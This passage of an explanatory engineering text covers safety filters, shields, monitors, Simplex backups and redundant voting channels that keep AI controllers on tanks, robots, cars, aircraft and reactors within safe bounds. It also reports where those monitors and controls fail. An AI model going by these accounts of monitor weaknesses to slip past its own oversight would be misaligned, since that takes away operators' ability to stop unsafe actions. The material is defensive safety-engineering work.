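|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 9.8 m | 0.2 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| 9.95 m | 0.05 m | 0.005 m/s | 0.005 m/s |

If the AI keeps requesting full inflow, the distance after *t* seconds is its starting value times e^(−*at*). With *a* = 0.1, a distance of 0.2 m shrinks to 0.074 m after 10 seconds and 0.01 m after 30, but it never reaches zero. A smaller *a* makes the filter act earlier. The filter starts reducing full-inflow requests above 9.9 m with *a* = 0.5, above 9.5 m with *a* = 0.1, and above 5 m with *a* = 0.01.

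When a controller has several outputs, many different changes could satisfy the condition. The filter usually picks the one closest to the AI's command *u*_AI by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* × *h*

The tank calculation assumes that the inflow changes as soon as the command does, but a valve that takes 4 seconds to close lags behind the command. Engineers can allow for this by measuring *h* from 9.775 m instead of 10 m and keeping the Simplex switch. If the lag then carries the level slightly past 9.775 m, the backup closes the valve and the tank doesn't overflow.

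A filter can also reach a state where no command meets its safety condition. Suppose a leak into the tank, which the AI doesn't control, raises the level by 0.01 m per second. Above 9.9 m, the leak alone exceeds the permitted rise, so even closing the valve doesn't meet the condition. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list this among the drawbacks of filters. They add that for some plants the optimisation is hard to finish on time, and that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, recommend filters partly because filters give smoother commands than switching does. Both can be right, because the tank's permitted inflow falls gradually when the level reading is steady but fluctuates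 when the reading is noisy.

For many machines, nobody has equations as simple as the tank's, so researchers build filters on models learned from data. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of such a filter on six simulated tasks. The filter worked for a pole balanced on a cart and for a small drone. But on two tasks with walking and running robots, it never enforced the speed limit during training, because its conditions were too easy to satisfy. A filter is therefore weak evidence of safety unless engineers also check that it intervenes when it should.

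### Fixed limits and shields

The simplest restriction is a fixed limit on the output. If the AI's command *u* has to lie between −1 and 1, a conventional program sends max(−1, min(1, *u*)) to the plant. This is easy to verify and needs no model or sensor, but the limit doesn't depend on the plant's state. If the tank's level could rise by at most 0.02 m per second, a tank at 9 m could still overflow in 50 seconds. To always prevent an overflow, a fixed limit would have to stop the level from ever rising, and the AI could then never fill the tank. Fixed limits work best where every permitted output is safe in every state. Adelard's examples are a robot that can't reach beyond a certain range and interlocks on the valves of a cooling system.

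Some controllers choose from a list of actions instead of setting a number, so a filter can't reduce their commands slightly. A shield removes the unsafe actions from the list or replaces the chosen one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield for an AI that operates a grid through actions such as disconnecting lines or changing generator output. The shield simulates each proposed action and allows it if no power line would exceed its capacity. Otherwise, it searches a small, precomputed set of actions that tend to reduce overloads and picks a safe one that changes the fewest controls.

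This check covers only the loads that result directly from the action, so an action could pass and still leave the grid with no safe options a few minutes later. The shield also depends on the simulation being accurate and on the small set containing at least one action that works.

Other shields also account for what could happen after an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that calculates this longer-term risk for every action in every state. In one demonstration, a simulated agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The shield blocks every action whose risk of ending in the lava exceeds a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, which keeps the agent some distance from the edge. The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risks can add up. A thousand actions that each had an immediate 0.001 chance of disaster would together have a 63% chance,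 and a fast controller may take a thousand actions in a few minutes.

### Environment, health and behaviour monitors

Adelard divides monitors for AI into three types according to what they examine. An environment monitor checks whether the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for. On the tank, it could check that the temperature and pump speed are within the range of the training data. This is easy for a few numbers but hard for images. For example, an object detector may work only in certain lighting, and deciding whether a picture meets that condition may be beyond current technology. Adelard suggests defining a narrower range that a monitor can check, or changing the surroundings, such as by installing more lamps. However, much of the AI's advantage is that it can handle new inputs, and it loses this if the owner allows only inputs that engineers have already tested.

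A health monitor examines the AI's internal state for signs that its output is uncertain. It may use a confidence score that the network produces, or measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Such a monitor is either part of the AI or relies on its outputs, so it shares many of the AI's weaknesses. Adelard warns that a confidence score is at best an approximation and that nobody should use it in a reliability calculation. A network that gives a confidence score of 99.9% may be wrong far more often than once in 1,000 times.

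A behaviour monitor, such as the Simplex monitor or the safety filter on the tank, checks the AI's outputs against fixed bounds. For physical control, this type of monitor deserves the most trust because its bounds can come from the equations of the plant, not from the AI's training data.

Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping AI out of the parts of a monitor that detect unsafe behaviour. Those parts need more assurance than the AI they check, and adding AI could make them impossible to verify. The paper concedes that some AI may behave in such complex ways that only another AI could monitor it, in which case the monitoring AI should preferably be simpler or more explainable.

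### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data an AI component was trained on. A network still gives an answer to such an input, but the answer may be badly wrong, so the backup should ideally take over. A detector can measure how much a new input, or the network's internal response to it, differs from those seen in training, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. A single reading far outside its usual range is much easier to detect than a combination of twenty normal readings that have never occurred together.

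Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors. They learn what is normal from the same training data as the AI, so gaps in the data can affect both. They also assume that the data in service has the same distribution as the training data. Adding detection sometimes makes the AI's ordinary predictions less accurate. Adelard would rather make the AI more robust to unfamiliar inputs and use the hazard analysis to examine what happens when the AI gets one wrong.

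Recent research supports this caution. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new warning signal that compares the likelihood of each change in a system with the likelihood of the reverse change. The comparison added no benefit, and a simpler version using only the forward likelihood detected problems sooner. The paper also warns that missed alarms can allow dangerous operation, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the detector.

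Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. The tank's monitor makes 172,800 checks a day, so a detector that wrongly raised an alarm once in 10,000 checks would do so about 17 times a day. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run rather than at each check. The method tests whether the plant still behaves as its safety proof assumed, which is a narrower question than whether an input is unfamiliar. It gathers statistical evidence that the barrier function is changing in a way the proof rules out, and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. On the tank, this could reveal the leak that the model left out. A stricter limit on false alarms requires more evidence, so the warning comes later.

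### Whether a good checker makes the AI unnecessary

Adelard raises an objection to the whole approach. If conventional software could determine the AI's correct output for every input, the owner would use that software instead. The reply is that recognising a safe command is often much easier than finding the best one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but can't verify a faster, more complicated program. They can run the fast program inside a verified framework that lets it rearrange items but not add, remove or alter any. A simple check then compares each item with the next, which takes 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items. Bubble sort may need about 500,000 to sort the same list. If the fast program is late or gets the order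 wrong, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the answer is always correct and usually arrives sooner than with bubble sort alone.

In control systems, the check can be even easier. Sha points out that the monitor only has to decide whether the plant could still recover after following a command, not whether the command is correct. An AI that runs the tank might forecast demand, electricity prices and pump wear, but the monitor needs only the level, the fastest it can rise and the time the valve takes to close. The monitor would also accept an AI that kept the tank empty, so it guarantees safety but not usefulness.

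The reply is much weaker for a protection system. To approve a decision not to trip, the monitor would have to establish that the plant is safe, so it would have to do the protection system's whole job. An owner could avoid this problem by letting the AI add trips to those of a conventional system but never cancel one. If the AI then missed a trip, the plant would be no worse protected than with the conventional system alone, although the AI's mistakes could still cause spurious trips.

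Adelard also doubts that a conventional backup will usually be available, since the AI is used for tasks that conventional equipment can't do. It expects control to pass to a person in most cases. That is reasonable for a task like recognising objects in images, but it seems too pessimistic for control systems. Even if no conventional controller can hold a tank's level steady, conventional equipment can still close the inlet.

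The quality of the AI matters even when the backup is good. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. A worse AI triggers the backup more often. If the AI would cause an overflow once a week, a backup that fails 1 time in 1,000 still lets the tank overflow about once in 19 years.

### A robot that strayed eleven metres

Jäger and colleagues tested how well a Simplex guarantee holds outside a simulation. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. The monitor decided every 0.05 seconds whether to switch to a conventional path-following controller. The researchers had computed in advance the states from which this controller could recover. To imitate a faulty AI, they reversed the main controller's steering.

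In an idealised simulation, the monitor only had to check one step ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs. The same one-step rule failed badly on the real robot.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Switches to the backup | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Furthest from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
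| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

(The figures combine three path curvatures and three choices of backup.)

The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors, so the real robot needed more room to recover than the model predicted. A more realistic simulation had suggested that looking 0.5 seconds ahead would be enough, which was nearly right. These longer look-ahead times were found by trial and error rather than proved. Jäger and colleagues propose including the missing effects in the computation, which would then produce the safety margin itself.

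A neural network then drove the robot along a realistic urban route, with the monitor checking 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. The backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting some switches at the start and end of the route. Three runs are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a network can keep control nearly all the time under such a monitor.

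Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, well within the 50 available. The true maximum may be higher, and the researchers want a formal analysis of it. They also saw a needless switch to the backup controller when the navigation software recalculated the path and the sudden change in curvature looked like a danger. The switch lasted only one step, but such mistakes have much more serious consequences on other machines.

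### The cost of needless switching

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback with a simulated self-driving car. A conventional program looked for obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and braked the car to a halt if the AI had missed one. The researchers replayed commands the AI had given on an empty road, so the car drove as if there were no obstacles. They ran each arrangement ten times.

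When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed every time and the monitored cars never did. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it, but the monitor often braked anyway.

| Arrangement | Crashes, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Time to complete the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
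| AI with the plain monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| AI with a monitor that uses lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The third arrangement breaks the usual rule against AI in the monitor, because the monitor relies on the AI for lane positions. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is independent of the obstacle detection that the monitor checks. If both fail at once, the car is at greater risk than with the plain monitor. Independence is hard to achieve here because both functions use the same sensors. The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails, and it covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

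In a separate test, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the AI's planner before resorting to the brakes. The car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its own lane, because the planner often had time to change lanes. Letting the AI correct its command can therefore avoid some needless stops if the warning comes early enough.

*RESCUE* (2026) makes a similar point about robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. An alarm is useful only if intervening can still work and would do more good than harm on average. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as an intervention, and an intervention prevents the accident half the time, intervening is worthwhile when more than 1 alarm in 500 is real. *RESCUE* recommends making this calculation with the false-alarm rate measured on new data, not the rate the monitor's designers aimed for.

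Needless interventions can also lead people to switch the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, which flies an F-16 fighter away from the ground if the pilot is about to crash. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. Lift doors should instead favour intervening, because reopening unnecessarily does little harm, while closing on someone can injure them.

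### Plants that cannot simply stop

The tank is safe once its valve has closed, and a car is usually safe once it has stopped away from traffic. Other systems have no safe state they can reach quickly. An aeroplane has to keep flying, a power grid can't switch off without causing a blackout, and a reactor still needs cooling after an emergency shutdown. In these systems, the backup has to stay in control, perhaps for hours.

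One solution is to find a pattern that the plant can safely repeat. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling in clear airspace and a spacecraft moving into a safe orbit. A spacecraft near another one can follow an elliptical path around it without using its engines, if it starts with the right combination of position and speed. An aeroplane can circle safely only until its fuel runs low, but that may give a person an hour to solve a problem that the AI created.

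Slow recovery can rule out Simplex. If the tank's valve took more than 200 seconds to close, no switching level would be low enough, because the full inflow could fill even an empty tank in that time. Engineers would need a faster valve, a smaller inflow or a drain.

The backup also works only under certain conditions. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or during landing or aerial refuelling. An AI that took an aircraft into one of those conditions would leave it without this protection, so the monitor has to keep the aircraft where the backup works.

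Sha gives an example without AI, the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses simpler rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used for more than 25 years. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can handle, even if the main controller could safely go beyond it. Such a backup may have to fly the aircraft for the rest of the journey, so engineers need evidence of both its hourly failure rate and how reliably it takes over.

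## Redundant safety systems and the failures they share

Monitors and backup controllers can fail too, so nuclear plants have several layers of protection between a fault and a release of radiation. Engineers call this defence in depth. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect it to remain useful with AI because safety never relies on a single layer, however robust. How much an extra layer helps depends on how often the plant needs it and whether it tends to fail at the same time as the others.

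### How a controller affects the protection behind it

Unprotected events rise in proportion to demands, so an AI controller that causes ten times as many demands needs a protection system ten times as reliable. If one failure in 10,000 demands was acceptable before, the limit becomes one in 100,000. Showing that the system meets this limit takes about 300,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000, and the tests must include any new kinds of demand the controller causes.

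An AI can have this effect without controlling anything. In discussing uses with minimal or no direct effect on safety, the regulators give the example of an AI that recommends less turbine maintenance. Suppose turbine faults trip the reactor once every two years, and the reduced maintenance raises this to twice a year. That quadruples these demands on the protection system, even if each recommendation looked sensible to the engineer who approved it.

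By the same calculation, an AI controller can also improve safety, since halving the number of demands halves the rate of unprotected events. But an increase in demands is much easier to detect than to rule out. If a plant that used to have one demand a decade has three in the first three years with a new controller, chance is an unlikely explanation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is still below one a decade takes 30 years without a demand.

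### When two channels fail together

Suppose two protection channels each miss 1 demand in 1,000, and either can shut the reactor down. If their failures are independent, both miss the same demand once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a software error they have in common. The probability that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

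or about 1 in 20,000. The second channel still makes the system 20 times as reliable as one channel, but not 1,000 times. The 5% is only an illustration, but the result depends almost entirely on it.

| Failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
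| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Once common causes exist, a third channel adds very little. Reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 1% helps far more.

Two copies of one frozen network share all of the network's own errors, because both give the same wrong answer to the same input. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) states that comparing two identical networks can detect only random hardware errors, such as a particle flipping a bit in memory.

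Engineers cannot assume that two different channels fail independently, and testing whether they do takes as long as testing the whole system. They need about 3 million tests to show that both channels fail together less than once in a million demands. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

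### Voting

When a system has several channels, engineers have to decide how many must agree before the plant trips. For the table, we assume each channel misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous conditions and wrongly reports danger in 1 in 1,000 safe ones.

| Channels needed for a trip | Missed trips, independent failures | Missed trips, 5% with a common cause | Spurious trips, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
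| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two of three | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Two of four | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

Compared with a single channel, letting either of two channels trip the plant prevents most missed trips but doubles the spurious ones. Requiring both to agree prevents most spurious trips but doubles the missed ones. The two-of-four rule that Westinghouse reactors use keeps both kinds of error low if the channels fail independently. When they can also fail from a common cause, it misses about as many trips as the either-of-two rule, because voting can't correct a mistake that all the channels make.

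Disagreement between channels is useful if the plant has a safe state to go to. Knight and Leveson give two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

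*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares a pair of programs with a majority vote among three. If 90% of programs are free of faults, a random pair has at least one good program 99% of the time, while a random trio has a good majority 97% of the time. The pair is therefore safer and needs one fewer program, but it stops the plant whenever its programs disagree.

### An experiment with 27 programs

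Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper is best known for an experiment on N-version programming. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without communicating, and a vote among the programs is supposed to hide the mistakes in any one of them.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked separately but followed the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

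Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results for more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

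Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They said the problem was too small, the testing too limited and the development process not disciplined enough. In their own study of six flight-control programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

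In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had never tested whether their programs failed independently. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose developers used a method close to the critics', had also rejected the assumption of independent failures.

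The critics had a point about development, though. Bishop lists eight similar faults in the 1986 experiment but only two in each of two later flight-control studies, although those studies compared fewer programs. One was the UCLA study. In the other, a vote among three programs failed about 13 times less often than a single program, on average. Bishop also suggests that the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case. Its logic, like reactor trip logic, often combines several conditions so that any one of them is enough to trigger the result. An error in one condition stays hidden while another condition is true, so errors in different programs tend to become visible on the same inputs.

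Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that a vote among three programs still cut the average failure probability 19-fold in the 1986 data. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been several hundred-fold.

The software researcher Les Hatton argued that three ordinary programs are a better investment than one excellent program. Littlewood and colleagues questioned whether this is generally true. When they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data, the benefit of voting mostly grew. But in NASA's data the benefit ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, and was smallest under the conditions where single programs were most reliable. An owner cannot tell in advance which pattern a new system will follow.

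### Why separate work leads to the same failures

The mathematical explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. A single program's failure probability is the average of θ over all inputs. If two programs come from the same kind of process, both fail with a probability equal to the average of θ², which is

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

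Unless every input is equally hard, separately written programs fail together more often than their overall failure rates would suggest. Suppose two programmers never communicate, and their mistakes on any given input are independent. If 99% of inputs never cause a failure and each program fails on 10% of the rest, each program fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

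Bishop describes a later version of this theory that covers programs from two different processes, A and B. It replaces the variance with the covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for A are also hard for B. The two never fail together if A fails only where B succeeds, so the aim should be to find methods that have difficulty with different inputs. Keeping two teams apart does not achieve this if both use the same method.

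AI coding tools can now produce many versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with 48 programs written by AI. More than half never failed, but there were 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they should have found the smallest circle that contains them.

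A vote among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The improvement came mostly from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times. The worst trio still failed 419 times, about as often as many of the ordinary faulty programs, because voting did not remove the mistake that the programs had in common.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among versions of a program achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is a bad sign for protection systems because they have to work in unusual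 conditions. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, although the study left out the largest models available.

### Whether separately trained networks make the same mistakes

These experiments concern programs with written rules, but separately trained neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several networks on images from a driving simulator and counted an error when a network missed an object or detected one that wasn't there.

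| Networks and cameras | Average share of objects that every network got wrong |
|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 19.4% |
| Two networks of related design, one camera | 15.6% |
| Two networks of different design, one camera | 7.8% |
| One network, five camera positions | 9.7% |
| Five different networks, one camera | 4.4% |

If five networks each got 19.4% of objects wrong independently, all five would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. The actual figure was more than 100 times higher. Adding a second network of a related design barely helped, while adding one of a different design removed more than half of the errors. The comparison put the extra cameras at a disadvantage, because objects visible from the centre were sometimes partly hidden from the sides. The cameras were also all of one type, and lidar or radar would probably share fewer of their failures.

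These figures are the best any voting rule could achieve, since they assume that the system picks the right answer whenever at least one network has it. Actual voting did less well. On a standard accuracy score, a single network reached 0.52 and a vote among four different networks reached 0.61. Requiring all five networks to agree lowered the score to 0.41, because the system ignored real objects that only some networks had detected.

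Training data seems to affect which errors systems share even more than design does. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that two image classifiers of the same design, trained on very different images, had fewer errors in common than two classifiers of different designs trained on the same images. One explanation is that any flexible network will learn the same misleading patterns from the same data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged, and were least correlated when the models were trained on different datasets.

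Developers may struggle to find different training data for each of a reactor's redundant networks. Real accidents are rare, so they would probably train all the networks on simulated ones. If they use one simulator and it misrepresents a type of leak, every network may learn the same wrong response. A second simulator, built by another team from different equations, could help more than a second network design.

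Large language models also make strongly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. For 98.4% of those legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

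It is unclear whether better models will reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the strongest models failed in more distinctive ways. None of these experiments used networks that read a plant's pressures and temperatures, so owners cannot use the results to estimate the common-cause share for a protection system. But the results are good reason not to assume that share is close to zero.

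### Choosing a backup that fails differently

An owner could back up an AI with a second AI, with conventional software, or with equipment that needs no software at all.

A second AI can handle tasks that nobody can write a rule for, such as recognising a pedestrian. But it will probably repeat some of the first AI's errors, and engineers cannot find out which by reading its weights. Bansal and colleagues give this weakness as a reason to use a different method or type of sensor instead.

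Conventional software can work on a different principle. The lidar program in their simulated car finds obstacles by geometry and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *k* × *x* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Engineers can use this formula to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. The program can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but avoiding a collision doesn't require that distinction.

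Conventional software can still fail because of a mistake in its requirements. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, they traced every remaining fault to an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and two of the faults appeared in two programs. If the designers of a plant overlook a hazard, the AI's training data and the backup's rules may both leave it out.

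Physical protection is the least likely to fail for the same reason as an AI, since a network's wrong answer cannot, for example, weaken concrete. Bishop's examples are control rods, water containing boron (which absorbs neutrons) and a concrete containment building. However, physical systems can also fail from a shared cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Physical protection may also act late. A containment building can keep radioactive material in, but it doesn't prevent damage to the reactor.

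These differences explain why the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC prefer simplicity. The regulators point out that engineering standards call for technology to be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few unknown types of failure remain. For many uses, they suggest combining AI with the simplest technology that can stop the AI's unknown failures from causing harm. They add that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

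Engineers can estimate the probability that a simple backup will fail, and it has few parts where a common cause of failure could go unnoticed. But simple rules are crude. A fixed pressure limit has to be low enough for the worst case, so it may trip the plant when a more sophisticated system would detect no danger.

The regulators do not always insist on a backup. Their example is an AI that handles radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet that workers normally reach into through gloves. The AI might damage the cabinet, but this risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers avoid.

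### When the AI is the protection system

An AI protection system is meant to catch dangers that simple rules miss, so those rules are a poor backup for it. Even an AI that can only add trips to those of a conventional system can be hard to justify.

If the conventional system misses 1 demand in 1,000 and the AI catches 90% of those, the combined failure probability is 1 in 10,000. Showing that the AI catches at least 90% takes only 29 failure-free tests, but every test has to be a demand that the conventional system would miss. Engineers can invent some of these, but they cannot draw a random sample of dangers that nobody has foreseen. If the conventional system usually misses demands because a sensor is wrong, an AI that reads the same sensor may miss them too.

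Added trips also carry a risk, because the reactor needs cooling after each one. With 0.1 demands a year, the AI in this example reduces the rate of unprotected events from 10 to 1 per 100,000 years. If the cooling system fails once in 10,000 trips, with equally serious results, and the AI causes one spurious trip a year, it adds 10 accidents per 100,000 years, more than the 9 it prevents.

If the AI replaces the conventional system, the owner has to show that the AI itself is reliable enough. The regulators warn that using AI at all would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are very high. They accept that new techniques may eventually verify that an AI is reliable enough for such a role, but developers would first have to demonstrate clearly that the techniques work.

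## Trials of AI controllers on reactors, fusion machines and aircraft

### The PUR-1 reactor

In July 2026, software running in Idaho adjusted the power of a nuclear reactor in Indiana, and nobody at the reactor had to move a control rod. Purdue University uses the reactor, Purdue University Reactor Number One (PUR-1), for teaching and research. It produces only enough power for about ten microwave ovens, according to the university's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It is the only reactor with fully digital controls that the NRC has licensed.

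Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor in real time* (2026) describes an ordinary automatic control loop that moved an auxiliary rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. The team then made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, usually in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to score better next time.

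Headlines about AI control therefore fit only the second stage. The laboratory's description of that stage is most naturally read as saying that the learned model chose each rod movement, but the laboratory doesn't state this outright, and its wording would also fit a model that only adjusted the settings of the ordinary control loop. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) says the learned model simulates the reactor's physics, whereas the laboratory says that separate software does this and that the model ran inside it.

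A related Purdue project shows why the distinction matters, because people could reasonably call it AI control even though its neural network only forecasts the effects of actions and doesn't choose between them. In slides from March 2026, the reactor's associate director, Chatzidakis (2026), describes a controller in which fixed rules first limit the possible actions and the network then forecasts what each would do. The controller scores each forecast using fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. It rules out any action that would break a safety constraint and takes the one with the highest score. A bad forecast could still lead to a bad choice, but engineers can read the rules that turn forecasts into choices.

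The reactor's own safety controls kept final authority throughout the July test, and the software probably had little power to do harm. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of the reactor, a simulation that live measurements keep in step with the real machine. Measurements leave the reactor through a one-way link, and the twin sends its commands only to a separate testbed in the reactor pool. The testbed has its own controller and moves its own rod, made of indium foils sealed in plastic. Moving this rod changes the chain reaction only slightly.

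This is probably the auxiliary rod from the July test, though neither account confirms it. If it is, the AI could not move the reactor's three real control rods, and the case for safety hardly depended on the AI. Bye advised much the same approach for a nuclear version of the tank controller.

The test shows that computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and a reactor in Indiana can work as one control loop. The laboratory doesn't report how often the software sent commands, how long the test lasted, how steady the power was or whether the safety controls ever intervened. Without an error figure for each stage, nobody can tell whether the learned model controlled the power better than the ordinary loop.

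### Microreactors in simulation

The evidence for reactors that produce megawatts comes from simulators. In *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture*, El-Genk and Schriener (2026) trained neural networks to start up a digital twin of the VSLLIM, a sodium-cooled microreactor design of 1 to 10 megawatts. Every 0.05 seconds, the controller read the reactor's power, coolant temperature and coolant flow, and the network set a target position for two groups of control rods. The goal was to raise the power from 0.5 to 10 megawatts over several hours.

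The conventional controller was both the baseline and the training target, because the networks were scored on how well they reproduced its startup. In the real-time tests that El-Genk and Schriener plot in detail, the rods stayed within 0.7% of the positions the conventional controller set. With three of the networks, power settled at 9.8, 9.93 and 10.02 megawatts. The networks copied the conventional controller well, but that can't show that a network controls a reactor better than existing methods.

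The conventional controller avoids power spikes by using a formula that holds the rods back until the core's temperature has caught up with the last movement. The networks had no such formula but also learned to raise the power without spikes, although one of them let it oscillate more in the first 50 minutes. Nobody can identify the part of the network that prevents spikes, so engineers would need other evidence that it will keep preventing them.

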